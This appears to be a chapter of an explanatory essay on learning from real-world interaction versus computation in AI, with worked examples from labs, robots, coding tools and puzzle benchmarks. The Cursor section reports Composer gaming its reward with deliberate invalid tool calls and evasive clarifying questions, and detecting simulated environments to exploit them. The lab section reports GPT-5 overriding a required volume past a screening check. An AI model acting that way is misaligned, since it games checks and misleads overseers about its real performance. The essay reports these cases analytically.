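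A separate AI agent, the critic, also checked each piece of work against the brief as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the critic approved the work or the money ran out. The Center found that this improved the results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. So a fallible judge can help during a search, even though a similar judge badly overestimated how much finished work people would accept.

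The models differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to one cause. Better pretraining could explain part of it, as Pachocki would expect, and so could more reinforcement learning on code. Developers also buy practice environments for office software, and a model that has practiced with spreadsheets or design programs doesn't need to transfer skills from mathematics. Anthropic's comparison doesn't separate these influences for the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the most striking in the table.

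An experiment could test whether training on checkable tasks also improves a model's work on tasks that can't be checked automatically. A developer would take two copies of one base model and give one extra training only on mathematics and code. Both copies would then attempt the same projects, chosen because they lack an automatic check, with the same tools and budget. Human judges would assess the results without knowing which copy produced them. If the trained copy did much better, that would be good evidence that the training helps with uncheckable work.

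The index also casts doubt on forecasts that assume models will improve at other jobs as fast as they do at software. Models usually do worse on software tasks that take people longer, but their success rate on the index doesn't fall with task length. They still can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

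Even this index covers only work that a person can judge soon after it is finished. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labour and projects that involved dealing with other people. They also left out jobs such as improving a website's position in search results, because evaluators would have had to wait to see whether the work had succeeded.

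## What learning from interaction has delivered and what it costs

The only way to find out whether a change to a website will bring in more visitors is to make the change and wait. Companies now let AI systems learn from this kind of result. In 2025 and 2026 they tried it with chemical reactions, robot arms and programmers' keystrokes, and models also became much better at working out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The learning worked in each setting, but the gains and the amount of human help varied a lot.

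### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

*Cell-free protein synthesis* makes proteins without living cells. A technician mixes DNA with *lysate*, the contents of broken-open bacteria, then adds salts, sugars and other reagents. The ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict, so finding a cheap mixture takes many experiments.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave this job to GPT-5. Each round had four steps:

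1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.
2. A program rejected any design that the laboratory's machines couldn't carry out.
3. Robots filled the wells, usually kept them warm for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so more light means more protein.
4. GPT-5 received the results as a data file and used them to plan the next round.

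The robots tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

GPT-5 deserves credit for only part of the saving. A litre of the old record mixture cost $1,676, and by the published figures a litre of the new one costs about $1,280. Only about $65 of the difference comes from cheaper reagents. The rest comes from using less lysate and DNA, and the laboratory's standard procedure set those amounts for every well. GPT-5 found mixtures that produced 27% more protein than the old record mixture despite containing less of both. If its best mixture had contained the old amounts of lysate and DNA and produced no more protein than it did, it would have cost about $530 a gram, which would still have been a record.

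Even the higher yield was partly the work of Ginkgo's staff, who improved the DNA and the lysate before the fourth round. At that point, GPT-5 also gained internet access, data-analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much GPT-5 had learned from the first three rounds.

The experiment also shows how noise slows learning. At first, the spread between identical wells was often more than 40% of their average. Averaging n wells reduces the uncertainty to

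spread / √n

With four wells per mixture, a 40% spread leaves an uncertainty of 20%, enough to hide a real improvement of 10%. GPT-5's laboratory notes included criticism of this variation. The staff then diluted some stock solutions and replaced ingredients that were forming solids, which reduced the typical spread to 17%. Without these changes, the same precision would have required about 22 wells per mixture instead of four.

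The six 20-hour incubations took only five days in total, so most of the six months was spent on other work. The first round alone used 146 plates. People wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, bought new reagents that GPT-5 had proposed, and retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes. Smith and colleagues report that ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff, account for most of the cost of such experiments.

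OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) cautions that the result covers one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in large enough amounts to see on a standard gel.

Investors expect much more from this approach. In 2025, Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers to automate materials research, raised $300 million. Lila Sciences, which is building AI-run laboratories for several sciences, raised more than $500 million.

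### Robots that practise

A robot that only imitates people tends to fail because its mistakes compound. If it grips a shirt slightly wrong, it faces a situation its training examples didn't include, so it is more likely to make a bigger mistake next. _π*0.6_ (2025), from the robotics start-up Physical Intelligence, describes a remedy. The robot first learns from human demonstrations. It then attempts the task, sometimes with a person ready to take over by remote control and show it how to recover. It learns from both these corrections and its own attempts.

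A robot that learns from its own attempts needs *credit assignment*, a way to work out which action caused a much later result. Physical Intelligence gives its robot a reward of −1 for every time step, 0 for finishing and a large penalty for failing. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the total reward still to come. Suppose the robot picks up the coffee holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle, and the prediction falls from −200 to −600. The drop shows that the grip was the mistake, even if the robot doesn't fail until it tries to insert the holder a minute later.

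Practice took hundreds of attempts per task. Four robots made 300 attempts at folding T-shirts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. Their success rate passed 90% after the first round, and by the end they were folding 50% more shirts an hour. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with a person ready to step in. Each attempt was limited to ten minutes, so a round took at most 160 hours of robot time. Retraining the model took an average of about 200 hours on a single high-end chip, and renting one for that long costs a few hundred dollars.

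Practice more than doubled the robots' successes per hour on the hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved their failures. The robots then made coffee from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory without interruption.

These gains are large enough to matter commercially, but they depended on people to give the demonstrations, judge whether each attempt had succeeded and set up the next one. Physical Intelligence also tested the robots in the same setting where they had practised, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform in a different kitchen. Learning was also slow by human standards. The robot needed two rounds of 600 attempts to learn to fold a shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where it had often failed. It then succeeded 97% of the time. A new employee would probably need one or two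 reminders, and Patel was complaining about this gap.

A simulator would avoid much of this labour. It can run thousands of attempts at once, and it resets the scene and scores each result automatically. In 2018 OpenAI used one to give a robot hand, in roughly two days, about a hundred years' worth of practice at turning a block.

The difficulty is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between what an agent encounters in simulation and in the real world. OpenAI dealt with it by randomly varying the simulated friction, weights and sizes, so the robot hand had to learn movements that worked across the variations. The real hand could then turn a real block, but a version trained without the variation mostly failed. This method covers only what engineers think to vary. Physical Intelligence's robots sometimes picked up two flattened boxes that had stuck together and had to put one back. A robot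 could learn to do this in a simulator only if someone had thought to make the boxes stick.

### Products that learn from their users

Software companies can collect experience much faster, because customers supply it as they work. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer either accepts a suggestion or keeps typing, and both responses provide a grounded reward.

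Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance p that the user will accept it is at least 25%. It could give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward learns to make no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's real reward is more complicated but works on the same principle.

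After each update, the old data describe the behaviour of a model no longer in use. Cursor therefore sends the new version of Tab to users and collects fresh responses, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected, which is useful but isn't evidence that it had become better at writing code.

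Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a five-hour cycle that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new version before release. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

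These are small gains for so much data. One reason is that users' responses are noisy. People reject good suggestions because they are in a hurry and accept bad ones without reading them. A company needs about 40,000 responses to each of two versions to reliably tell which is better if one satisfies users 50% of the time and the other 51%. Cursor has that many, but a small company might wait months for them. Another reason is that Composer had already trained extensively in simulated programming environments.

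Jackson and colleagues explain that those simulations work well because a computer is easy to imitate. The person using it is much harder to imitate, and learning from real users removes the need to do so. It also prevents the model from exploiting flaws in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, an engineer at Cursor, says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks that might earn more reward there.

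Learning from real users doesn't stop reward hacking. Cursor used to discard any attempt in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to open a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded attempts weren't penalized. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed and corrected both faults. Jackson and colleagues argue that users make such tricks easier to spot, because a user who gets no help complains, while a simulator only records a higher score. Their argument holds for failures users can see, but it is less reassuring about code that looks fine at first and breaks a year later.

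Most users now respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect responses to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer jobs, because users will be judging finished work.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent can learn by acting in an unfamiliar environment. The test is a set of small puzzle games on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the agent can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, the first easy enough that a player can sometimes pass it by accident. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

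*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives an example from the game FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which surrounding tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ. A player has to discover this by clicking and watching what changes.

The score rewards players who learn from few actions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a completed level is

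(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI scores 1% on the level. Thinking between actions is not counted. This is a demanding standard. People solved every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The best models scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still put the newer GPT-5.5 at only 0.43%. Then scores rose very quickly:

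| Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% |

Memory was much of what held the earlier models back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much output.

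ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similarly large effect for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write and 99.9% in an adapted setup that preserved its reasoning. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor reached 100% in the adapted setup.

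In another test, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving guards, and to compare its predictions with what happened on screen. This is a small example of the simulators that Javed wants agents to build and learn from.

However, some of the learning may have happened before the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor and only tied two rivals. In one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than the older model. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' models saw a great many tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks,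 which would count as search during training.

Even so, near-perfect scores on games the models hadn't seen are strong evidence that current models can learn rules from a modest number of actions. But the games are much easier to learn from than a laboratory or a kitchen, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, the player has unlimited time to think, and each game has a definite end.

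### Learning from weather records

Weather forecasters can't experiment on the atmosphere, but they have decades of measurements. Google DeepMind trained its 2023 model GraphCast on 39 years of records. The model predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours ago, and training reduces the difference between its prediction and the recorded weather. To forecast up to ten days ahead, GraphCast feeds its predictions back in as input. It beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

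No one had to label data or take risks to train GraphCast, because the next measurement supplies the right answer, much as the next word does in pretraining. But the training data required decades of measurements from satellites, balloons and weather stations, which governments had already paid for. Instruments also leave gaps in the records, and meteorologists fill them with a physics-based simulation that they adjust to fit the measurements, so GraphCast learned partly from what people already knew about the atmosphere.

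Rare events are harder to learn because the record contains few of them. For a hurricane model released in 2025, DeepMind added training data on nearly 5,000 storms from 45 years. In tests on recent seasons, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were on average 140 kilometres more accurate than those of a leading conventional system. More computing power could help a model learn more from these storms, but DeepMind can only collect data on new storms as they occur.

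Observation works well here because forecasters only want to know what will happen next. It is less reliable for deciding what to do. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, hospital records may show that people who take it die more often, even if it helps them. A trial that assigns the drug at random avoids this bias.

### Notes or weights

A model can keep what it learns in its *context*, the text it can read while working, or in its weights. The results above divide as follows:

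| What the model learned | Where it kept the learning | What a fresh copy starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Protein mixtures | Context | Nothing, unless someone gives it the files |
| Rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game | Context | Nothing, unless it gets the notes |
| Folding shirts, making coffee | Weights | The skill |
| When to suggest an edit | Weights | The skill |
| Forecasting the weather | Weights | The skill |

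In these examples, learning in context was faster than learning in the weights, but it didn't last. Astra could work out a game from fewer actions than most people need, but the next copy would have to learn the game again. Learning in the weights took hundreds of attempts for Physical Intelligence's robots and millions of responses for Cursor's models, but every later copy has the improvement.

The model's context is also limited. OpenAI's test on the puzzle games allowed 175,000 tokens before the model had to summarise, and a summary can omit a detail that matters later. A person who has worked somewhere for ten years relies on far more experience than would fit in that context.

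Moving that experience into the weights risks catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its old task requires a + b = 10, and training has settled on a = 5 and b = 5. A new task requires a = 8. Training on the new task alone raises a to 8 and leaves b at 5, because b has no effect on the new task. For the old task, a + b is now 13 instead of 10. Weights of 8 and 2 would suit both tasks, but training can find them only if it also includes examples of the old task.

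Mixing in old examples is therefore the standard remedy. It works, but it requires storing the old data and training on it again. Physical Intelligence goes further and starts every round from the original pretrained model, using all the data collected so far for that task, which stops errors from building up over successive rounds. It also trains a separate version for each task, so the one that makes coffee doesn't need to be able to fold shirts. Cursor runs standard tests on each new version of Composer and releases it only if they show no serious loss of ability.

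These methods are good enough for a product, but they aren't the single lifelong stream of experience that Silver and Sutton described. Sequoia Capital reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop. The published tests of that algorithm used small networks and dealt mainly with a different problem, the way a network gets worse at learning anything new after long training. Nobody has shown that it cures forgetting in a model the size of GPT-5.

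Developers could also combine the two kinds of learning by letting a model solve problems in context, then training the next model on the solutions that worked. Smith and colleagues think their laboratory produced enough data, almost 150,000 measurements, to support reinforcement learning. In the experiment itself, GPT-5 read the results but was not trained on them.

### Trials that can do harm

An agent can't find better actions without trying some that may be worse. For Tab, a bad attempt is an unwanted suggestion that disappears when the user keeps typing. A delivery robot that tries a new way to cross the road could injure someone, and it would need many near misses to learn exactly how dangerous the crossing is.

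Checking actions before they happen removes some of the danger. The program that screened GPT-5's experiments limited the ingredients and their volumes, and only two of the 480 plates designed over the six rounds had serious flaws. In one of them, GPT-5 had overridden the required volume of a base ingredient to make room for others. The screening program missed the change, so the wells got too much liquid, and the staff then tightened the check. The same gap could have been much more serious in a laboratory that handled explosives. OpenAI also warns that models able to improve laboratory procedures may create biosecurity risks, which a check on volumes does not reduce.

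Demonstrations also make exploration safer, because the agent starts with behaviour that mostly works. Physical Intelligence's robots depart only slightly from movements they have already learned, and a person can take over during some attempts. But an agent that stays close to what people showed it is unlikely to discover a completely different method. Physical Intelligence describes its approach to exploration as fairly naive.

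A developer can let an agent make its worst mistakes in a simulator and then release it gradually, first under supervision and later alone. But the simulator can prepare the agent only for dangers that somebody anticipated.

### Who owns the experience

Cursor's training signal comes from people working on their own code, which is often a trade secret. A model that trains on one company's code might later suggest very similar code to a competitor. The same problem arises with a doctor's notes or a factory's settings. It gets worse as agents take on whole jobs, because a record of the job may contain most of what makes a business valuable.

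Customers can refuse to let a developer train on their data, but if the most secretive companies all refuse, the model learns least about their work. Developers can also use *federated learning*, in which each customer's machine calculates an update to the model's weights and sends only that update. Google has trained its phone keyboard this way. Updates can still reveal something about the data behind them, so engineers may add random noise, but the model then needs more data to learn the same thing.

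Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would let a company benefit from its own experience without sharing it with rivals. Keeping the experience in context gives the company even more control, since deleting a file of notes is far easier than removing a fact from a model's weights. But then no other customer benefits, so what one hospital learns from its mistakes doesn't help other hospitals.

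## Deciding when to compute and when to observe

A drug company can spend money on more simulation or on another laboratory test. It should choose whichever it expects to improve its final decision more per dollar. If it expects neither to be worth its cost, it should stop investigating and decide.

Applying this rule requires estimating the *value of information* from an observation and the *value of computation* from further thought. Both ideas date from the 1960s.

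### What an observation is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the value of information in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). The value of news depends on the decision it could change. Howard objected that bits measure how surprising news is, not how much it matters. If someone is as likely to lose everything in the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either carries the same number of bits.

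Let a be an action, U(a) its payoff and o the result of an observation. Then

value of information = E[max over a of E(U(a) | o)] − max over a of E(U(a))

The first term is the average payoff for someone who sees the result before choosing. The second is the best average payoff for someone who has to choose without it.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Suppose its cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from zero to $2 million. The best bid is $1.25 million, for an average profit of $281,250. Learning its own cost before bidding would add about $10,400 to that average. Learning the rivals' lowest bid would add $281,250, or 27 times as much, although the company is only twice as uncertain about it, because the company could then bid just below it whenever the contract looks profitable.

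These figures are for perfect information, so they are upper limits on what any real investigation is worth. This company should pay no more than $10,400 to study its own costs.

### What a calculation is worth

James Matheson applied the same reasoning to computing in 1968, using Howard's bidding problem. In his version, the company can learn its exact cost by building a prototype. It can also refine its estimate with a complete analysis, or with a few random samples from a computer simulation.

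| Before bidding, the company | Average profit before this expense | Expense | Average profit after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | $281,250 | $0 | $281,250 |
| Builds a prototype | $291,667 | $20,000 | $271,667 |
| Makes a complete analysis | $284,722 | $3,000 | $281,722 |
| Runs one simulated sample | $282,400 | $750 | $281,650 |
| Runs three | $283,520 | $1,450 | $282,070 |
| Runs four | $283,830 | $1,800 | $282,030 |

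Three samples are the best value. The prototype is by far the most informative option, but it costs about twice what the information is worth. The ranking depends on prices. If the prototype cost less than about $9,600, it would be better value than every kind of computing in the table. Even a free analysis would bring only a third of the prototype's gain, because the company would still be unsure of its cost.

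Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald brought the idea into AI in the late 1980s as a way for a program to control its own search. If Û(a) is the program's current estimate of an action's payoff and Û′(a) is its estimate after a calculation, then

value of computation = E[max over a of Û′(a)] − max over a of Û(a) − cost of the calculation

Suppose a game program rates its best move at 10 and another move at 8. Looking further ahead will change the second rating to 12 or 4, with equal probability. Half the time the program will switch moves and gain 2, so the calculation gains 1 on average, before accounting for the computing time. If the rating could change only to 9 or 7, the calculation would gain nothing, because the program would play the same move either way.

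Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) describes an Othello program that always ran the calculation with the highest net value and moved when none was worth the time it would take. It won six of eight games against a standard program that looked six moves ahead. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, but it used far less computation, examining about 76,000 positions to the other program's 4.6 million.

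Judging calculations one at a time can be misleading, because several results together may change a decision when no single result could. A doctor might need three good trial results before switching to a new drug. Judged on its own, the first trial seems useless, so the doctor never starts. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove that this short-sighted rule can stop too early but never continues when the best possible plan would stop.

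They also point out that a simulated trial usually takes the same amount of computation however badly it turns out, so a program can examine unpromising actions that would be foolish to try in the world.

Tasks differ a lot in how much they penalise thinking relative to acting. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games penalise extra actions but not extra thought, so to get a high score, a model should think for as long as thinking might improve its next move. Someone paying for the computing might want it to act sooner.

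### Screening 10,000 compounds

Suppose a company has 10,000 candidate compounds, of which 1% work. A laboratory test costs $500 and is always accurate. Testing everything costs $5 million and finds all 100 working compounds, a cost of $50,000 per working compound.

The company also has a simulation that costs $1 per compound. It passes 80% of the good compounds and 5% of the bad ones. Running it on all 10,000 compounds costs $10,000 and leaves 80 good compounds and 495 bad ones. Testing those 575 costs another $287,500, so the company pays about $3,700 for each good compound it finds.

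| Bad compounds the simulation passes | Compounds to test | Total cost | Cost per working compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 179 | $99,500 | $1,244 |
| 5% | 575 | $297,500 | $3,719 |
| 50% | 5,030 | $2,525,000 | $31,563 |
| 80% | 8,000 | $4,010,000 | $50,125 |
| No simulation | 10,000 | $5,000,000 | $50,000 |

At a 5% error rate, the simulation raises a test's chance of success from 1% to about 14%, which makes each test worth about 14 times as much. At an 80% error rate, the simulation passes bad compounds as often as good ones, so using it is no better than picking compounds at random.

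Making the simulation free would reduce the cost per working compound only from $3,719 to $3,594, because laboratory tests make up 97% of the total. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the cost by two-thirds.

The rule also shows where to use a better calculation. Suppose a more detailed simulation costs $10 per compound and would reject another 99 bad compounds without losing any good ones. That would save $49,500 in laboratory tests. Running it on all 10,000 compounds would cost $100,000, which is more than it would save. Running it only on the 575 that passed the cheap simulation would cost $5,750 and save the same amount in tests.

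The simulation misses 20 working compounds. To find them, the company would have to test all 9,425 rejects, at a cost of about $236,000 per working compound. Testing makes sense only if each of those compounds is worth more than that. The company can ignore them if any working compound will do, but perhaps not if it is looking for a rare one with no side effects.

This assumes that the company knows the error rate. A simulation that was accurate for one family of compounds may be much less accurate for another, which laboratory tests will reveal but more simulation runs won't. Among the first 100 compounds that pass, about 14 should work if the error rate is 5%, but only one or two if it is 50%. The 100 tests cost $50,000, while the difference between the two error rates is worth over $2 million. The results could also help engineers correct the simulation.

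So computing makes observations more valuable, but it can keep doing so only if some observations are used to check the computing. These checks have to include a few compounds the simulation rejected, because otherwise the company will never learn what kinds of good compound the simulation misses.

### Practising in a learned model

An agent that learns a world model must choose at every moment between taking another real step and practising on imagined ones. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna, an early design that alternates between the two. After each real step, Dyna updates its model with what happened, then takes k imagined steps in the model and learns from them as it does from real ones.

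Sutton tested imagined steps in a maze of 54 squares, with a reward only at the goal. The program estimates how good each square is from the reward for the next step and the estimated value of the square it leads to. After the first trip, it has learned only that the square next to the goal is good. Each further trip would extend this knowledge back by only about one square without imagined steps, but with them the program can carry the estimates back through the maze before it walks the route again. With 100 imagined steps per real step, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

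In another test, Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route in place. Two versions of the program never found the shortcut, because they kept practising in a model that didn't include it. The version that found it received a bonus for trying actions it hadn't tried recently, which grew with the square root of the time since the last try. The bonus is a crude estimate of the value of new information. Before the shortcut opened, this version collected rewards slightly more slowly than the others, because it spent some of its steps checking for changes. A drug company should likewise test a few of the candidates it would otherwise reject, in case its predictions about them are wrong.

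Dyna stored its maze in a table, but a table can't list every state of a robot with continuous joint angles. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, instead used neural networks to predict the next state and reward. Their method, MBPO, starts from a state the agent has encountered, predicts a few steps from there, and trains the agent on the results. On a simulated four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm without a model did after three million. Training the model-free algorithm harder on the real data alone gave only a small gain, so most of the improvement came from the predicted steps.

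Video games show larger savings. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, learned 26 Atari games from two hours of play each. According to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), its median score was 116% of a human player's. DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, reached a median of 96% with 500 times as much data, though its average score was somewhat higher than EfficientZero's. DQN was several years older, so the learned model can't account for the whole difference.

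The advantage shrinks when data is plentiful. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports that its agent clearly beat DreamerV3, another agent that practises in a learned model, when both had little data, but that its lead over other methods narrowed as the amount of data grew. In all these experiments the "real" steps took place in games or physics simulators, which never wear out or change, so the savings on a physical robot could be smaller.

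### When the model's errors cancel the gain

Errors accumulate in a long imagined sequence. If each imagined step has a 99% chance of being realistic, a 15-step sequence stays realistic 86% of the time, a 200-step sequence 13% of the time, and a 500-step sequence less than 1% of the time. Janner and colleagues saw this pattern in a hopping robot. Imagining one step at a time gave much of the benefit, 200-step sequences did worse than short ones, and 500-step sequences were too inaccurate to learn from.

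They also worked out how far an agent's real performance could fall below its performance in this mixture of real and imagined experience. With k imagined steps, the shortfall is at most

2r_max × [γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m / (1 − γ)]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward for a step, and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. ε_π measures how much the agent's behaviour has changed since it collected the real data, and ε_m is the model's error per step. The first two terms shrink as k grows, because imagined steps show the results of the agent's current behaviour and the stored data show those of its old behaviour. The last term grows because the model's errors add up. Comparing the limit for k steps with the limit for k + 1 shows that another imagined step improves the guarantee as long as

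γ^k × ε_π > ε_m

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, 69 imagined steps are justified if the model error is 0.05, and 11 if it is 0.09. If the error is 0.10 or more, the agent should use only real data.

Without evidence of how accurate the model is when the agent's behaviour changes, the theory must be based on a worst-case assumption, under which imagined steps never help. Janner and colleagues therefore measured the model's error. It rose as the agent's behaviour changed, but more slowly when the model had learned from more real data, so observations made computing more useful, as they did in the laboratory.

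Later users of MBPO often trained on 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This can fail badly. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tested MBPO on 15 tasks from DeepMind's collection of simulated robots. On six of them it never did better than random behaviour, although the same algorithm learned well without the imagined data. On those six tasks, the model's prediction errors stayed above 25%, and on the hopping tasks they exceeded 100%. On six tasks from another collection, where MBPO worked well, the errors fell well below 25%. Both collections use the same physics software, so a developer couldn't easily have predicted which tasks would fail.

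Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried several modern remedies and concluded that the problem was fundamental, but that now looks too pessimistic. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) traced failures of this kind to specific faults in how MBPO trains its model, including one that kept it from learning the rewards properly. Correcting the faults restored the performance of two related algorithms. DreamerV3 also learns very efficiently on DeepMind's collection, so imagined practice can work there with a suitable model. But the uncorrected algorithms failed even though they had ways of filtering out imagined data for which the model's uncertainty was high, so a model's confidence is a poor substitute for checking its predictions against real steps.

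## How fast each route lets capabilities rise

A programmer whose test takes one second could run about 31.5 million tests in a year, using each result to choose the next test. A biologist whose assay takes a week could run 52, and a doctor whose trial takes a year could run one. Faster chips might cut the programmer's test to a tenth of a second, but cells would still grow at the same speed. The pace of progress therefore depends on how long each test takes and how many tests must be run one after another.

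### Running trials side by side

Laboratories can partly make up for slow trials by running many at once. A wheat breeder with 520 plots can compare 520 varieties in one season, which would take 520 seasons on a single plot. This works well if the breeder already has the varieties, but much less well if next year's candidates have to come from crossing this year's best plants.

Picking the best of N candidates adds at most log₂ N bits, so the season with 520 plots can yield about nine bits. Running ten one-week trials at a time for a year also gives 520 trials, but each week's trials can build on the previous week's best result, so the gain can reach 52 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 173. Noise would keep both well below these limits.

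Running more trials reduces the noise in the results, but each trial still takes just as long. A drug trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, even with a million patients.

### The slow remainder

Most projects mix computing with waiting for results from the world. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent computing and 10 spent waiting. If computing becomes 100 times faster and the waiting stays the same, the project takes 10.9 days, so it speeds up about nine times. If computing took only 50 of the 100 days, the same improvement would shorten the project to 50.5 days, only about doubling its speed.

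In general, if a share f of the time speeds up by a factor of s, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent computing | Computing 10 times faster | Computing 100 times faster | Computing takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

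Natural processes account for only some of the waiting in experiments. GPT-5's protein project took six months, including five days of incubation. If it had needed only those five days, it would have gone about 36 times faster. Much of the remaining time went to human work that a company could automate or organise better.

Better predictions can also reduce the number of cycles. If a project needs ten field trials that each take a year, and a good simulation makes seven of them unnecessary, the project finishes in three years instead of ten.

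### Search has its own limit

A search inside a computer isn't slowed by the pace of real-world events, but each equal gain usually requires multiplying the computation. At AlphaProof's rate of 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points per doubling of computation, raising its Olympiad score from 58% to 80% would take about 16 more doublings, or some 65,000 times as much computation. A laboratory whose available computation doubled every year would need about 16 years.

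Training can change this. Suppose problems come in levels, each ten times harder than the last, so that an untrained model needs 1,000 attempts for a success at the first level, 10,000 at the second and 100,000 at the third. If training on each level's successes raises the pass rate on all later levels tenfold, the model needs 1,000 attempts at every level and can keep advancing at a steady pace on the same chips. If training raises the pass rate only fivefold, the number of attempts needed doubles at every level, and a fixed supply of chips soon becomes too small.

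No known training method sustains the tenfold gain indefinitely. Khatri and colleagues found that returns from a fixed method level off, and that better methods raise the ceiling. How fast search can improve AI in the long run therefore depends on how fast researchers find better methods.

### AI research as the mixed case

AI research has features of both routes. Like chemists, AI researchers have to run experiments to learn the results, but the experiments run on a computer, produce a number, and don't depend on slow physical processes such as crop growth.

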